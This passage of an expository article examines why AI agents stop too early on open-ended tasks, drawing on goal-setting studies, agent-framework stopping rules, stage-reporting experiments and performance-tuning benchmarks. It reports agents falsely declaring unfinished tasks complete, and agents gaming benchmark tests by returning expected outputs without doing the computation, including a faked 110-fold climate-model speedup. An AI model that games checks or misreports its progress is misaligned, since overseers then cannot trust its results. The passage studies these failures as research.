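Softgoals are more useful for choosing between options. Van Lamsweerde's *Reasoning About Alternative Requirements Options* adds a simple quantitative technique to Mylopoulos's method for comparing alternatives by how they affect softgoals. For the shop, a team could record that the $3,500 machine helps speed a lot and hurts costs a lot, while the $1,200 machine helps both, without deciding what latency would be low enough. KAOS, a method van Lamsweerde helped develop, has "achieve" goals that generate behaviour, "maintain"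 goals that restrict it, and a separate category of "optimize" goals for comparing possible behaviours.

Vranas's pairs of propositions can't represent such rankings. He sets aside what he calls "thick" prescriptions, such as "don't smoke; but if you do, at least smoke in moderation", in which some violations are better than others. "Get latency below 300 ms, or as close as you can" is also thick. An agent that reaches 310 ms misses the target but does better than one that stops at 400 ms.

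### What people do when told to do their best

In the 1960s, Edwin Locke began a series of laboratory experiments that tested how people respond to an order that sets no standard. He gave people the same task, such as solving arithmetic problems, but told some to do their best and gave others a specific, difficult target. He then compared how much they got done.

People with specific, difficult goals usually did more than people told to do their best. In *Building a Practically Useful Theory of Goal Setting and Task Motivation*, Locke and Latham (2002) report that meta-analyses, which combine results from many studies, found a difference of 0.42 to 0.80 standard deviations. If performance follows a bell curve, the average person with such a goal did better than about 66% to 79% of those told to do their best.

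*The "Practical Significance" of Locke's Theory of Goal Setting* (Latham and Baldes, 1975) reports a similar effect outside the laboratory, among drivers who hauled logs to a mill in 36 trucks. When the company told them to do their best, they loaded the trucks to about 60% of the legal weight limit. The company then gave them a goal of 94%. Loads rose to about 80% in the first month but fell to 70% in the second, when drivers were testing whether the company would punish them for missing the goal. Loads then rose to around 90% and stayed there. The study had no control group, so other changes could have contributed, but loads had been low for months and rose as soon as the company set the goal.

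Locke and Latham argue that "do your best" has no external reference point, so people decide for themselves what counts as their best and accept a wide range of results. This is very close to the linguists' account of "reduce" and "improve". However, Locke and Latham's explanation concerns what people will accept from themselves, so we can't assume the effect is the same size in software.

The comparison also changes two things at once, because the goals were both specific and difficult. *Separating the Effects of Goal Specificity from Goal Level* (Locke, Chah, Harrison and colleagues, 1989) varied specificity and difficulty independently. More difficult goals raised performance, while more specific goals mainly made people's results more alike. An order to reduce latency to 475 ms is specific but easy to meet, so it would probably achieve very little.

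Specific goals can also do harm. *Goals Gone Wild* (Ordóñez, Schweitzer, Galinsky and colleagues, 2009) collects the evidence, including an experiment in which Barry Staw and Richard Boettger asked students to correct a paragraph with mistakes in both grammar and content. Students with a specific goal for one kind of mistake tended to overlook the other, and those told to do their best corrected more of both. Specific goals can also hurt performance on unfamiliar, complex tasks, because people pursue the target before they have found a good method. Locke and Latham accept this and recommend that beginners aim to learn a number of methods instead.

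Specific goals can also encourage cheating. Schweitzer, Ordóñez and Douma (2004), in *Goal Setting as a Motivator of Unethical Behavior*, had people make words from sets of letters and mark their own work. Those who missed a specific goal were more likely to overstate their scores than those told to do their best, even when reaching the goal earned them no money. They were especially likely to do so when they had narrowly missed it. *Goals Gone Wild* describes how the retailer Sears set its car repair staff a sales target of $147 an hour in the early 1990s. Staff responded by overcharging customers and making unnecessary repairs.

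Locke and Latham replied in the same year that their critics relied too much on anecdotes and selectively chosen studies. The objection is reasonable for the Sears case, which can't show how often targets lead to fraud. It is weaker for the word-making experiment, which compared different goals on the same task. But that experiment also can't show how common such cheating is in workplaces.

A target may also give people a reason to stop. Colin Camerer and colleagues found in 1997 that New York taxi drivers worked fewer hours on days when they earned more per hour, as if they went home once they had made a certain amount. *Goals Gone Wild* uses this as an example of a goal that limits what people achieve. But in 2015 Henry Farber analysed a much larger set of trip records and found that drivers generally worked longer when they could earn more.

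## How an AI agent judges that its work is finished

An agent's run always ends, even when its instructions have no endpoint. *The Unreliable Progress Bar* (Wang, Wang and Wu, 2026) surveys 17 widely used agent frameworks. In 13 of them, a signal from the model normally ends the run. Three others rely on their own code, which checks the state of the program or counts turns. The documentation for the last, CrewAI, describes a cap on turns but not how a normal run ends. The frameworks were chosen to cover the field, not at random, so these numbers can't be used to estimate shares for agent software in general.

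### What ends a run

| What the runtime looks for | Examples |
|---|---|
| A reply that requests no tool | OpenAI Agents SDK, Claude Agent SDK, LangChain |
| A call to a special "finish" tool | smolagents, Google ADK, the classic version of AutoGPT |
| An agreed phrase in the model's text | CAMEL, AutoGen |
| An event or condition in the program itself | LlamaIndex Workflows, Dify |
| A cap on turns or spending | Semantic Kernel, and several of the others as a backstop |

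Six of the 13 frameworks end the run when a reply requests no tool. An agent acts by asking the runtime to run a tool, such as a database command. If a reply contains only text, the runtime has nothing to run and treats the text as the final answer. Suppose the shop's agent writes "I have reduced checkout latency from 480 ms to 479 ms" and requests no tool. The run ends without the runtime comparing 479 ms with anything. The run would also end if the agent wrote that it was about to add a database index but didn't request the command.

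The source code of the coding agent OpenHands has one status for having completed the current task and another for being stuck. When the agent replies with text but no tool request, OpenHands always records the task as completed.

A finish tool or an agreed phrase makes the signal more deliberate, since the model can't produce it just by writing an ordinary message. But the runtime still acts on the signal without checking the result.

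A cap ends the run whatever the model produces. Semantic Kernel stops after five rounds by default and the Vercel AI SDK after 20 steps, while OpenHands allows 500. Caps keep a stuck agent from running up costs forever, but reaching one isn't evidence that the work is finished, because a cap limits turns or spending and doesn't measure the result. With a cap of 20 turns, the run ends at the twentieth turn whether latency is then 479 ms, 300 ms or 900 ms. A cap is like "for an hour", which limits how long the agent works on latency, rather than "in an hour", which implies a point at which the reduction is complete.

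### Premature termination and its opposite

*Diagnosing with Insights* (Bi, Gao and colleagues, 2026) defines premature termination as stopping before the work meets the required end conditions. Its diagnostic tool, AgentScope, extracts those conditions, including any required answer format, from the instructions and uses a language model to check whether the final output meets them. The paper calls the opposite failure, in which an agent continues to reason or call tools after producing its final answer, "termination miss".

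The definition of premature termination works well for "write ten tests" but is little use for "reduce checkout latency", because an agent satisfies the literal wording of that order at 479 ms. A broader notion, the premature stop, is more useful for such orders. An agent makes a premature stop when it ends its work before reaching the result the requester wanted, although it could have achieved more with an acceptable amount of time and resources.

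The term "termination miss" is also too narrow for open-ended work, because it covers only what an agent does after giving a final answer. An agent that spends a week saving fractions of a millisecond has not yet given one. "Runaway execution" covers this case too, because it means continuing after further change has stopped being worthwhile or has begun to do harm.

Even when a task has clear end conditions, these failures are hard to diagnose from a record of the run. To test AgentScope, Bi and colleagues planted ten kinds of failure, including premature termination and termination miss, in successful runs, producing 303 failed runs. AgentScope's diagnosis included the right kind of failure in 42% to 46% of them. A language model that read the whole record at once did so in 18% to 21%.

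### Asking an agent how far it has got

In one run that Wang and colleagues describe, a GPT model had a telecom support task that required an excellent connection speed, which the benchmark defined as 200 megabits per second (Mbps) or more. The measured speed was 27.5 Mbps when the model called the "done" tool, and the runtime ended the run. English has no fixed standard for an "excellent" speed, but the task's designers had set one, so the agent clearly stopped too early.

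The run comes from tau2-bench, a benchmark in which agents handle telecom and retail support. In a mode without a customer, the agent works alone and ends the run itself by calling a tool. GPT-4.1 scored zero on 63 of the 114 telecom tasks in this mode, and the newer GPT-5.5 scored zero on 30. These figures don't show how often the models ended a run because they wrongly judged the task complete, since an agent that has run out of ideas might call the same tool.

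To measure such misjudgements directly, Wang and colleagues used the ordinary mode, in which a simulated customer talks to the agent. They added one instruction, which told the agent to end every message to the customer with a tag for one of four stages:

- The agent is still gathering information.
- It is ready to act but has changed nothing yet.
- It has changed something, but the task is not finished.
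- Nothing remains to be done.

For each message, a program computed the true stage without looking at the tag. It replayed the conversation up to that point in a fresh copy of the environment and read the resulting state. A task counted as complete when the benchmark's own conditions held, such as a working connection. For 20 tasks, the agent also had to transfer the customer to a human. The environment looks the same while an agent is gathering information and when it is ready to act, so either tag counted as correct before the first change.

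Of the 11 models that ran all the telecom tasks, four left out the tag at least 90% of the time. The table shows how often seven others reported the right stage.

| Model | Before acting | Mid-task | After completion |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 90.6% | 5.8% | 88.9% |
| GPT-5.5 | 99.4% | 11.5% | 87.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 95.5% | 42.3% | 67.5% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 99.6% | 100.0% | 48.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 79.5% | about 16% | 84.1% |
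| Grok 4.6 | 96.4% | about 54% | 92.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 98.6% | 74.1% | 63.8% |

The table shows the results for GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra after Wang and colleagues removed a JSON wrapper from their replies. GPT-6 Astra wrapped every reply in JSON, a format programs use to exchange data, and GPT-5.6 Sol wrapped about a third of its replies. The strict scoring program rejected tags inside the wrapper, so GPT-6 Astra originally scored zero at every stage. The corrected figures are the relevant ones for judging whether a model can tell how far it has got, but a real runtime that required a bare tag could not have used the wrapped replies.

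GPT-4.1, GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5 were least accurate in the middle of a task, and their accuracy fell as the middle went on. Claude Sonnet 5 was right in 30.5% of cases in the first fifth of the mid-task stretch and 5.1% in the last fifth. Every mid-task report was wrong in 44% to 67% of the runs with at least two such reports, depending on the model. In most of these runs, the customer's phone had several faults at once.

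Among the five models whose worst stage was mid-task, 82% to 90% of the readable wrong tags were out of date, naming a stage before the first change, and the other 10% to 18% marked the task as complete. An out-of-date tag makes a progress bar inaccurate but wouldn't make a runtime stop early, whereas a false completion tag would. GPT-4.1's mid-task reports were nearly all wrong, so these percentages suggest that roughly 9% to 17% of them falsely marked the task as complete.

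GPT-6 Astra had the opposite weakness. It never mislabeled a task in progress, but after completion more than half of its tags were still for an earlier stage. Claude Opus 5, which Wang and colleagues scored on 106 of the 114 tasks, showed a milder form of the same pattern. Its tags were correct 94.7% of the time mid-task and 63.6% of the time after completion. A runtime that relied on these tags would rarely stop either model too early, but would often keep a finished run going.

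Much of this may come from ambiguity in "nothing remains to be done". GPT-6 Astra didn't report completion at any of 18 points after it had transferred a customer to a human, or at any of 42 points at which a fault was gone but the customer had not yet confirmed it. A support worker might well wait for the customer to say the phone works before closing the case. The scoring placed the endpoint at the repair, while the model's tags fit an endpoint at the customer's confirmation. Wang and colleagues identified confirmations by searching for words like "fixed" and "thanks", and they don't claim to have found the cause. If this reading is right, some of the errors are disagreements about when the task ends rather than about the state of the phone.

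Differences in reasoning also make it harder to compare newer models with older ones. Most models ran with reasoning off or at its lowest setting, but Grok 4.6 reasoned at length. In a second test with scripted conversations, Claude Opus 5 reported finished tasks correctly 98.8% of the time, so it is not always as cautious as it was on tau2-bench.

### Why reminders and second questions help so little

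Wang and colleagues' scripted test, StageIF, places every model at the same point in the same conversation. In one of its 12 scenarios, a user wants to move a meeting to Friday and then notify the participants. The script stops after the meeting has moved but before the participants are notified, so the model should report that work remains.

In the main experiment, six of the seven models gave correct reports less often before completion than after it, by 29 to 89 percentage points. For GPT-5.5, the gap was four points and could be due to chance. The failures differed from those on tau2-bench. The models mostly left out the report or called the next tool instead of writing to the user, and they seldom named the wrong stage.

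Calling the next tool may not really be a failure. The instructions required a stage marker only in text replies, so an agent that notified the participants straight away arguably broke no reporting rule, though it did skip a message the script expected. StageIF therefore shows that a runtime can't count on getting a report mid-task, but it is weaker evidence about whether models know what remains to be done.

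Wang and colleagues tried several remedies. Stating the true stage in the prompt closed at most one-sixth of the gap for the six models. A reminder at the end of the conversation raised the rate of correct reports by at most 9.3 points. Switching on reasoning, which they could verify for four models, mostly replaced missing reports with tool calls.

Asking models directly which stage a task had reached worked better, but only for some errors. Models that were waiting for information answered correctly in 98% of 2,654 cases. But when models had already reported an unfinished task as complete, Wang and colleagues asked the same question 820 times and got the same wrong answer every time. Removing the earlier report from the conversation hardly helped. Asking "Are you sure you have finished?" is therefore a weak safeguard when an agent has just signalled that it has finished.

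In one experiment, Wang and colleagues kept the task the same but took away the tool for the remaining step and added a note that another system would handle it. The step was still undone, yet false reports of completion rose from 6.2% to 64.4% across nine models. A model could have been using "complete" to mean that its own part was over, but an engineer who reads the word in a log would probably take it to mean that the participants know about the new time.

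### When the runtime checks the result itself

How a run ends can affect whether the task gets done. Wang and colleagues ran eight models on their 12 scenarios six times each under different rules. One version stopped when the model reported completion or left out its stage marker. Another handed control to a simulated user whenever the model did not request a tool. In the other versions, the runtime checked its own records and prompted the model to continue if a step was missing.

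| Rule | Tasks completed | Stopped for a missing marker | Stopped on a false report of completion | Stalled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stage marker | 40.8% | 22.7% | 1.6% | 33.3% |
| No tool request | 53.8% | 0% | 0% | 45.5% |
| Runtime check, plain message | 40.8% | 0% | 0% | 59.0% |
| Runtime check, message allowing default values | 81.1% | 0% | 0% | 18.6% |

A run counts as stalled if the agent turned to a user who had nothing to add. The user's messages in the first two versions also allowed default values, so the fairest comparison is between these two and the last row, where the runtime check did much better. But when the check's message didn't allow default values, the check did no better than the stage marker. Part of the problem was that the agents kept asking for details nobody would supply, and no stopping rule fixes that by itself. Two of the eight models accounted for 110 of the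 131 stops for a missing marker.

The runtime could check whether each task was finished because every task had two steps, and the runtime's records showed whether both had happened. All the experiments in *The Unreliable Progress Bar* have an endpoint of this kind, which somebody set before the run began. When an agent is told to reduce latency, the runtime has nothing to check until somebody chooses a target figure. Results on performance-tuning tasks, where the score can always improve, give more direct evidence of how agents decide to stop in that situation.

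### Does "was building" mean "built"?

An agent also has to interpret the words of its task and its own notes. The inference from "was V-ing" to "V-ed" is a good test of whether language models distinguish telic from atelic descriptions, because it is invalid for telic ones. For example, "the carpenter was building a gazebo" does not imply that the carpenter built one.

Dowty called this the imperfective paradox. "Was building a gazebo" seems to describe part of an event of building a gazebo, but if the carpenter gives up, no such event takes place. Dowty proposed that the progressive is true if the event reaches its endpoint in every "inertia world", a possible world in which things carry on from that moment without interruption. The actual world need not be an inertia world, so the progressive can be true even if the carpenter never finishes.

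*The Imperfective Paradox in Large Language Models* (Ma and Miyao, 2026) tested seven open-weight models with about 7 to 9 billion parameters. The test had 400 items, two for each of 100 telic and 100 atelic verbs. One item had a plain progressive sentence, and the other added an interruption. For each item, the model labeled the corresponding past-tense sentence "True", "False" or "Unknown".

| First sentence | Second sentence | Correct label |
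|---|---|---|
| The athletes were running on the track | The athletes ran on the track | True |
| The same, but it started to hail | The athletes ran on the track | True |
| The carpenter was building a gazebo | The carpenter built a gazebo | Unknown |
| The same, but a storm destroyed the unfinished frame | The carpenter built a gazebo | False |

Despite instructions to act as strict logicians and avoid common-sense assumptions, six of the seven models wrongly answered "True" to between 94% and 100% of the plain telic items, like the third row. Qwen2.5 did so for 53%. The models also answered "True" to nearly all the plain atelic items, where it is correct. Their high scores on running and singing are therefore not evidence of understanding, because a rule that turns every "was V-ing" into "V-ed" would produce the same answers.

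Even when the text made clear that the carpenter was interrupted and never finished the gazebo, the models still accepted that he had built it in 46% to 75% of such items.

### What prompting and size changed

Ma and Miyao tried three other prompts. One explained the difference between activities and accomplishments, with examples. Another asked the model to work out step by step whether the event had an endpoint and had reached it. The last asked the model, before it chose a label, to give three ways the event could have failed to reach its result. The table gives averages over the seven models, calculated from Ma and Miyao's results.

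| Prompt | "True" for telic items (wrong) | "True" for atelic items (right) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic instructions | 91% | 99% | 8 points |
| Explanation of the rule | 62% | 94% | 32 points |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 33% | 60% | 27 points |
| Three possible failures first | 19% | 22% | 3 points |

A model that understood the distinction would score 0% in the first column and 100% in the second. Asking for possible failures nearly removed the error on telic items, but only by making most models reject items of both kinds. Llama 3.1 and Gemma 2 went from accepting almost every atelic item to accepting none. Step-by-step reasoning had a similar but weaker effect. In one example, the model treated "running" as an activity the athletes might not have completed.

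Ma and Miyao describe the results of explaining the rule as mixed. DeepSeek's error rate stayed at 100%, and Mistral's fell only from 97% to 94%. But judged by how well models distinguished the two kinds of verbs, and not by error rate alone, this prompt did best of the three on average. Llama's error rate, for example, fell from 98% to 45%, and it still accepted 99% of the atelic items.

Model size affected the error rate more than prompting did. Within the Qwen2.5 family, the error rate under the basic instructions was 100% for the model with 1.5 billion parameters, 53% at 7 billion, 61% at 14 billion, 9% at 32 billion and 16% at 72 billion. The improvement wasn't steady, but the two largest models did much better than the rest while still accepting over 90% of the atelic items.

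Ma and Miyao suggest that the models represent the difference between "was building" and "built", but that expectations about success override it. Their evidence is weak. They measured how similar the two forms look inside BERT, an older model that was not among the seven, and compared only four groups of verbs. The correlation was not statistically significant.

### Disputed labels, and the step from descriptions to orders

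Ma and Miyao's list of telic verbs includes "clean", "dry", "sharpen" and "empty", all labelled "Unknown". But on Kennedy and Levin's analysis, "the shirt was drying" does entail "the shirt dried" if "dried" means only "became drier". A model's answer of "True" is logically valid on this weaker reading. The telic label is especially doubtful for "sharpen", because sharpness has no maximum. The atelic list has the reverse problem with "grow", "shrink" and "fade", since a colour can fade completely. Labelling single verbs can't capture these double readings.

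The main finding holds despite these doubts. The telic list also contains 39 verbs of creation, such as "build", "knit" and "write", most of which have nothing to do with degrees. On these verbs alone, six of the seven models wrongly inferred completion in 95% to 100% of cases, and Qwen2.5 did so in 49%. However, the study can't show how models treat degree achievements.

It also doesn't measure how often human readers assume that the carpenter finished. Three native speakers checked only that the sentences were grammatical, natural and clear. The models were small, and even the largest dates from 2024, so the error rates can't be assumed to hold for current frontier models. The results for the large Qwen2.5 models give some reason to expect that frontier models do better.

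The items were also descriptions rather than orders. Inferring "reduced" from "was reducing" is harmless, but inferring "cleaned up" from "was cleaning up" can do damage. Suppose an agent resumes a long task and reads in its own notes that it "was cleaning up the folder". If it tends to read the progressive as implying completion, it would treat the job as done and stop too early. This risk is plausible, but Ma and Miyao tested isolated sentences, and an agent can open the folder and look.

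### Can a program tell whether a sentence has an endpoint?

Computational linguists tried to detect telicity automatically long before AI agents existed. According to the survey by Friedrich and colleagues, Eric Siegel and Kathleen McKeown used counts of verb behavior in large text collections in the 1990s. A verb that often occurs in the progressive, for example, is more likely to be atelic. In 2017, Annemarie Friedrich and Damyana Gateva used Czech translations, because the form of a Czech verb usually shows whether an event is complete. Later classifiers built on models like BERT scored well on the available test sets, but their confidence was just as high when they were wrong. This is a serious fault for an agent deciding whether to stop, because it can't rely on low confidence as a signal to ask.

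Xia, Kordjamshidi and Ke (2026), in *Modeling the Developmental Shift in Telicity Acquisition*, turned the classic "in an hour" test into a calculation. They added "in an hour" and "for an hour" to sentences from recorded conversations between children and adults, and used the small language model GPT-2 to measure which version was more surprising. The surprisal of a word is −log₂ of its probability, so a word with a probability of 1/8 has a surprisal of 3 bits. Adding up the surprisal of every word gives *S* for each version, and the score is

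> [*S*(sentence + "for an hour") − *S*(sentence + "in an hour")] ÷ number of words

A positive score means that "in an hour" fits better, so the program labels the sentence telic. Suppose GPT-2 assigns "for an hour" one-eighth the probability of "in an hour" after "He ate the apple". The difference is 3 bits, and each version of the sentence has seven words, so the score is 3/7, or about 0.43.

On these labels, the best clue to telicity in the children's speech was a word like "the" or "a" after the verb, while in the adults' speech the type of verb mattered more. Xia and colleagues conclude that children first rely on a simple grammatical cue and only later on verb meanings. But that cue predicted the labels for the children's sentences perfectly, which is suspicious. Since the labels come from GPT-2, which learned from adult writing, the rule may describe how GPT-2 processes short sentences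 rather than how children think about events.

Comparison with human judgement gives another reason for caution. Three linguists judged 200 of the sentences, and the program's labels matched their combined verdict on 70.5%. Labelling every sentence atelic would have scored 77%, because that was the linguists' verdict on 154 of the 200. Of the 55 sentences that GPT-2 marked as telic, the linguists' verdict was also telic for only 21. Xia and colleagues also report 87.5% agreement on a more lenient count.

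The linguists' disagreements are more informative about endpoints. At least two of the three agreed on 96% of the 200 sentences, but all three agreed on only 43.5%, and 69 sentences raised a question of ambiguity. They disagreed partly over whether to accept sentences like "I ate an apple for an hour", which stricter judges reject and others take to mean that some of the apple was left. Judgments also differ between languages. In a 1998 experiment by Angeliek van Hout, cited by Xia and colleagues, Dutch adults treated a limited object, such as a glass of milk, as setting an endpoint about 78% of the time, and English-speaking adults only about 25%.

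Newer models would probably imitate the linguists' judgments better than GPT-2 does. But if trained judges often disagree about short, everyday sentences, an agent with a more accurate classifier would still be unsure whether "clean up the logs" sets an endpoint, and it wouldn't know how clean the logs have to be.

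## Why agents stop too early on open-ended tasks

Speeding up software is a good test of how agents handle a missing endpoint. Running time provides an exact scale, but "make it faster" doesn't specify how fast the program must be. Researchers can also check whether an agent could have gone further by comparing its result with what other agents or human experts achieved on the same program.

*Accelerate Bench* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) gave 16 agents the same 32 working programs to speed up, mostly scientific applications such as airflow and ocean simulations. Agents had up to eight hours for each program. As often as they liked, they could run a test that checked the program's output and usually reported its speedup. A separate program then scored the final version, partly on inputs the agents hadn't seen.

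Of the 512 final versions, 472 were correct, but many were hardly faster than the originals. One of Liu and colleagues' thresholds is a 1.25-fold speedup, a 20% cut in running time that would take the shop's checkout from 480 ms to 384 ms. The two leading agents, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Opus 5.5, missed this threshold with only one of their 60 correct programs. The other 14 agents missed it with 125 of 412, or 30%.

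A small gain isn't necessarily a premature stop. It has at least four possible explanations:

- The agent accepted any improvement as enough.
- The agent could do no better.
- The agent ran out of time, money or tokens.
- The agent judged that further changes were too risky.

An agent that could do no better hasn't stopped too early, and caution is a premature stop only if the agent misjudged the risk.

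### What the agents were told

Whether a small gain counts as stopping early also depends on the exact instructions.

Liu and colleagues describe their task statements without quoting one in full. Each statement specifies what the program must still compute, what the agent may change, and how the reward works. A correct program earns

> reward = 1 − new running time ÷ original running time

and a program that is wrong or no faster earns zero. A 1.25-fold speedup therefore earns 0.2, a twofold speedup 0.5 and a tenfold speedup 0.9. No speedup completes the task, but the formula makes it clear that more is better. The order is close to "make this as fast as you can in eight hours", so an agent that settles for 1.1-fold with hours left has probably stopped too early.

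*PERFOPT-Bench* (Cui, Ma and colleagues, 2026) tested seven combinations of model and agent framework on 12 deliberately slow C programs. The prompt began "Execute the tasks described in issue.md", a file that described a performance problem and named the measure to improve. The prompt also told agents to work without waiting for a user, to check their work with a test script, and to run the script again after completing the task. It gave no target speedup, but the test script checked whether the program had reached a certain speedup, so an agent could easily have treated passing the test as the endpoint. Stopping there would be reasonable by the only standard the agent could see, even though the benchmark's score kept rising with further speedup.

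In the GSO and SWE-fficiency benchmarks, agents speed up widely used Python libraries and are scored against a human expert's result. *PerfAgent* (Deng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) used all 102 GSO tasks and a 100-task version of SWE-fficiency. Its prompt includes the line "Iterate until the performance has significantly improved and all tests pass." Like "lengthen the rope significantly," this sets an endpoint without specifying where it is. The next line tells the agent to look for remaining bottlenecks and resolve them. The experts' median speedup was 2.43-fold on GSO and 3.57-fold on the SWE-fficiency tasks, but the prompt didn't give the expert's figure. An agent could reasonably consider a 1.4-fold speedup significant and still fall far short of the expert's.

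### Could the agents have done better?

On Accelerate Bench, Claude Sonnet 5.5 reached at least 1.25-fold on all 32 tasks, so none of the 125 small gains was the most that the program allowed. This doesn't show that weaker models could have found the same improvements, but it is a reason not to infer a limit from failed attempts. On seven of the tasks, none of the 12 agents tested on an earlier version of the benchmark had reached 1.25-fold. The comparison is rough because Liu and colleagues changed the task statements, tests and hardware between the versions.

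Repeated runs of one agent are better evidence of what that agent can do. *HPCAgent-Bench* (Budanaz, Paleari and colleagues, 2026) ran two models 20 times each on the same small programs. On a string-matching program, Qwen3.8-27B's results ranged from half the original speed to almost 100 times that speed. Five runs ended with a textbook algorithm that was typically 10% slower than the original program. Four others combined a lookup table with several threads and were typically 79 times faster, so the five poor results didn't reflect the limits of the model.

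On a program that computes a running total in which earlier terms fade, OSS-120B ended at 99% of the original speed in all 20 runs at the usual setting. Qwen3.8-27B made the same program about four times faster in one of its runs, but OSS-120B may have been unable to do better.

PERFOPT-Bench includes similar contrasts. In the OpenCode framework, Claude Opus 4.7 made a text-processing program 23.5 times faster, but in Claude Code it made the program only 1.04 times faster. Cui and colleagues ran each combination of model and framework once, so the difference could come from the framework or from chance. On a task based on the SQLite database, no combination produced a speedup of more than 1.28 times, so a small gain there may be close to what was possible.

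Some large speedups also did not reflect real progress. Cui and colleagues found seven cases in which agents had exploited the way the benchmark tested their programs. In some, the program produced the expected answers without doing the required computation. One such shortcut made a climate model appear 110 times faster, and the researchers discarded that result. For the other six cases, they repeated the task with explicit rules against shortcuts. In these reruns, GPT-5.5 in Codex achieved a genuine 13.1-fold speedup on a program that solves systems of equations, but Kimi-K2.6 in OpenCode made it 1% slower.

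A shortcut can be hard to tell from a legitimate optimization, because engineers often tune a program for the data it will handle. Cui and colleagues distinguish them by asking whether the improvement would hold if the data changed. A single expert reviewed the suspicious cases, and Cui and colleagues acknowledge that some could be open to interpretation.

### Did they run out of time or money?

The eight-hour limit probably explains few of the small gains on Accelerate Bench. In the earlier version, Liu and colleagues added up the time for 91 runs that were interrupted and resumed. The median total was 2.9 hours, and only ten exceeded eight hours. However, interrupted runs may not be typical, and the figures come from older tasks.

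Deng and colleagues tested the effect of budget by raising the limit on the SWE-fficiency tasks from $5 to $10. Their agent could submit up to five versions of each program. With $5, it submitted at least one version on 89 of the 100 tasks and a third version on only 40. With $10, these figures rose to 98 and 67. The larger budget raised the average speedup by the fifth round from 2.7-fold to 4.0-fold, but it raised the share of tasks on which the agent matched the expert only from 74% to 77%.

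### Was further change too risky?

Every change to a program could break it, and a broken program gets no credit on Accelerate Bench. In one run, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash was speeding up an airflow simulation and chose a method that took 4.30 seconds over one that took 3.03 seconds in its own tests. The faster method's errors were well within the permitted limit, but they changed unpredictably with its settings, and the agent rejected it because it might fail on other inputs.

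The final program earned a reward of 0.456 for a 1.84-fold speedup. If the faster method had kept its advantage in the final scoring, it would have earned about 0.616. The slower method therefore maximized expected reward only if the faster one had less than a 74% chance of passing (0.456 ÷ 0.616). Liu and colleagues didn't run the rejected version through the final scoring, so it is unknown whether the cautious choice earned more reward.

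The same calculation makes caution a weak explanation for stopping at very small gains. A 1.1-fold speedup scores only 0.09, while a twofold speedup scores 0.5. An agent at 1.1-fold should try for twofold even with only a 20% chance of producing a correct program, because the expected score is 0.1.

Agents may still be more cautious than the reward justifies. In one experiment on GSO, Deng and colleagues gave an agent the measured speedup after each submission. When they also told it which tests had failed, the share of correct programs rose from 91% to 96%, but the share of tasks with at least a 1.2-fold speedup fell from 68% to 47%. The agent may have avoided ambitious changes after seeing failures, or it may have used its remaining attempts for repairs. On the SWE-fficiency tasks, the share with at least a 1.2-fold speedup stayed at 64% when the agent received the same added feedback.

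### What agents find when they continue

If an agent stops and later finds further gains, it stopped before reaching its limit. Cui and colleagues tested for this in a small pilot with two tasks and two setups, GPT-5.5 in Codex and Claude Opus 4.7 in Claude Code. When the first session stopped, the agent summarized what it had tried and how well each attempt had worked. A fresh session then used the summary to continue from the modified program.

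| Program | First session | Second session | Speedup after first | Speedup after second | Further gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data store | Codex | Codex | 1.80× | 2.07× | 15% |
| Data store | Claude Code | Claude Code | 2.39× | 3.29× | 38% |
| Data store | Codex | Claude Code | 1.57× | 3.90× | 148% |
| Data store | Claude Code | Codex | 1.65× | 2.22× | 35% |
| Machine-learning software | Codex | Codex | 7.78× | 9.34× | 20% |
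| Machine-learning software | Claude Code | Claude Code | 9.60× | 17.14× | 79% |
| Machine-learning software | Codex | Claude Code | 10.76× | 15.28× | 42% |
| Machine-learning software | Claude Code | Codex | 10.39× | 10.57× | 2% |

The four sequences in which the same setup ran both sessions are the most informative, because in the others the second setup may have been more capable. In these four, the second session improved the result by a further 15% to 79%, so the setup had not reached its limit when the first session stopped.

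The pilot fits the idea that the first session accepted too small an improvement, but it doesn't establish it. The second session also had extra time and a fresh start, which might help an agent that had become stuck. A request to continue implies that the first result wasn't enough, so the instruction had also changed. Cui and colleagues note that they didn't compare the restarts with longer single sessions or with restarts that had no summary. The second session could also keep the first one's program if nothing else worked, which makes a decline unlikely. The 2% gain may just be measurement noise.

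When the first agent was asked for the summary, it was also asked why it had stopped. Cui and colleagues don't report its answers, which could have helped to distinguish between the explanations, although agents are often wrong about their own progress.

Even the second sessions may have stopped well short of what was possible, since Claude Code had made the same data store 23.2 times faster in the main experiment. Cui and colleagues don't explain why its first sessions in the pilot made the store only 1.65 and 2.39 times faster. If the conditions were the same, how far this agent gets before it stops varies enormously from run to run.

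When the agent signals that it has finished, Deng and colleagues' runtime tests the program and measures its speed. It then sends back the results with a summary of where the program still spends its time, and prompts the agent to continue. After at most five submissions, it keeps the fastest correct version. With GPT-5.1 on GSO, the average speedup rose from 2.5-fold after the first submission to 6.4-fold after the fifth.

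In one task, the agent had to speed up text replacement in NumPy, a library for numerical computing. Its five submissions were 1.40, 2.36, 5.56, 5.87 and 5.85 times faster than the original. The first would have been the final result if the runtime had accepted the agent's signal that it was finished. The jump from 2.36 to 5.56 came when a summary showed that the remaining delay was in code the agent hadn't yet rewritten.

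To separate the effect of continuing from the effect of this information, Deng and colleagues also tested a version that sent back only the measured speed. The table shows the share of tasks on which each approach matched the expert, after the researchers removed suspected cheating. OpenHands, the comparison agent, ended its runs in the normal way.

| Approach with GPT-5.1 | GSO | SWE-fficiency tasks |
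|---|---|---|
| OpenHands, one run | 19.6% | 26% |
| OpenHands, best of five separate runs | 26.5% | 68% |
| Up to five rounds, speed only | 29.4% | 46% |
| Up to five rounds, full feedback | 39.2% | 74% |

Continuing with only the measured speed as feedback did better than a single OpenHands run on both benchmarks, although the different agent frameworks could account for some of the gap. But it did much worse than the best of five fresh starts on the SWE-fficiency tasks, so persistence alone is evidently not enough. An agent can also get stuck on a poor approach, and a new start or better information may then help more than another attempt at the same idea.

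The results were much weaker with Kimi-K2, a less capable model. Full feedback raised its share of expert-level results on GSO only from 3.9% to 5.9%, a difference of two tasks, and from 22% to 32% on the SWE-fficiency tasks. Deng and colleagues found that open-source models often failed to pick out the relevant information or make the suggested changes, so stopping early is only part of the problem for such models.

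### Does a visible score keep agents working?

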